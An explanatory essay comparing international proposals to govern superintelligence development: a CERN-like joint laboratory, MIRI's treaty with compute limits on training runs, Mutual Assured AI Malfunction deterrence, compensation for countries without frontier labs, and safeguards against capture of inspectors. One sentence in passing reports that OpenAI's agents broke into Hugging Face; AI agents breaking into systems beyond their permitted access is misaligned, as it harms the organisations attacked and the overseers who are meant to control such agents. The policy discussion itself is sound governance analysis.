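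**A joint international laboratory** would try to end the race by sharing the benefits among its members. Its supporters often compare it to CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments run together near Geneva. Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including an international body, knows how to make a superintelligence safe. A laboratory without rivals could at least take as long as it needed, and Scher and colleagues suggest that a cautious, globally monitored project might be one condition for ending the halt they propose. But member countries could still take home what their scientists had learned and start secret projects, so the laboratory would need much the same inspections as a halt. Any large training run outside the laboratory would itself be a violation, which would give inspectors an advantage that the planners of 1946 wanted for uranium.

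**The treaty to halt work towards superintelligence** is the most detailed of the six. Scher and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that considers human extinction a likely result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. A council led by the United States and China would run it. Members would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. They would also restrict research but let people keep using existing models. They would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could then disrupt the work directly. The training limit is so low that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times the permitted computing.

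Leaders would have to give up enormous gains, perhaps for decades, because of a danger that experts disagree about. Bostrom's argument about the people who die while waiting also applies fully to a halt that long. Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more than governments accept from any other technology. They admit that the political will doesn't exist, and propose starting with transparency and adding restrictions in stages. Their answer would persuade a leader who believed the 10% figure, but not one who put the risk at 0.01%.

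The treaty also assumes that existing models are safe enough to leave running, which gets harder to defend as models improve. Barnett made the same assumption in August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a harmful one, and the leading companies are racing to build models that automate AI research. Once such a model exists, members would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

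**The threat of sabotage** would need no treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country made an aggressive bid to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, at first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme with missiles. Hendrycks and his coauthors hope that, knowing this, no country would try.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that countries could tell when to attack a rival's AI project. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the line nobody may cross, but automation increases gradually, and the last step might happen too quickly for anyone to react. Sabotage might also only delay a project. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a model, and Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Wildeford,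 in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts sabotage with nuclear deterrence, where everyone would recognise an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that countries will be tempted to sabotage a rival's project whether or not anyone recommends it, so agreed warnings and gradual steps would make a dangerous situation more predictable.

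They are probably right about the temptation, but the penalty is weak. Political scientists at RAND have pointed out that a country loses its project whether a rival destroys it or the country gives it up. If sabotage only cancels the 1 point that cheating gains, *L* is 1, and deterrence works only if detection is certain. Wasted money raises *L* somewhat, and attacks on other targets would raise it much further, but at the risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat. MAIM also lets a single leader start a war over an intelligence report that might be wrong, without first persuading a legislature.

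Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a path towards inspections, which countries might accept to avoid an attack. MIRI considers the argument circular, because a country needs to see what its rival is doing before it can make a believable threat. A halt to building new data centres would be easier to observe than a halt to automated research, so MIRI would prefer deterrence to start at the earlier stage of construction.

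### Countries without leading AI companies

Most governments have no frontier developer to restrain, but they could host one that wanted to escape the rules. They also own a growing number of chips. Scher and colleagues would persuade these governments to join an agreement by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and would use sanctions if that failed.

The losses to countries that can't build their own AI models would depend on the agreement. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic research group, expects competition between Chinese and American developers to pass more of AI's gains to users. Cheap models that anyone can download especially benefit these countries. A halt in AI development would leave them with only today's models, so they would have a fair claim to compensation.

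Barnett suggests that governments limit how many AI chips small buyers can purchase and offer those buyers access over the internet instead. The chips would stay in large data centres that are easy to monitor. But a country that depended on an American or Chinese data centre could lose its hospitals' AI systems in a trade dispute. Poorer countries have a similar worry about promises of pandemic vaccines.

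A country could admit inspectors each year and receive that year's computing time or money in return. This would reduce the need for trust, because neither side would ever have given much more than it had received. The ozone treaty's fund for poorer countries is a precedent, and had received $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett. Monitored data centres on the country's own territory would protect it better than a promise of access to computing abroad, because a foreign government couldn't switch them off as easily.

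### Who would control the inspectors?

An international body strong enough to stop a superpower's AI project would be worth capturing. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that begins with an executive council of two governments. It could help those governments keep everyone else out of an industry they already dominate. Other countries might not accept such a council as legitimate. Barrett recalls that when Britain brought climate change to the UN Security Council, many countries without a seat were angry because they wanted to discuss it in the General Assembly, where each has a vote.

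The same powers could also help governments control their own citizens. Officials who monitor data centres and interview researchers could use what they learn against critics. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the alternative is worse, since between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence built by a private company. Their argument is strongest if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. If it is still decades away, governments would gain these surveillance powers long before the danger arose.

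One proposal is to limit an international body's authority, share control of it among several countries and make its work transparent. An inspection agency that owns no powerful models also has much less to steal or misuse than a joint laboratory that owns the world's best model. If separate teams from rival countries could each inspect a site and publish what they found, bribing or threatening one team wouldn't be enough to hide a violation.

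A veto would protect members if the agency were captured, but it would also let the most powerful members cheat without being punished, which is why Baruch opposed it in 1946. One compromise would let any member refuse to join in a punishment, but not stop inspectors from publishing their evidence. A superpower could still escape sanctions, but its leader would have to explain the evidence to voters or party colleagues, and to every country that had kept the agreement.
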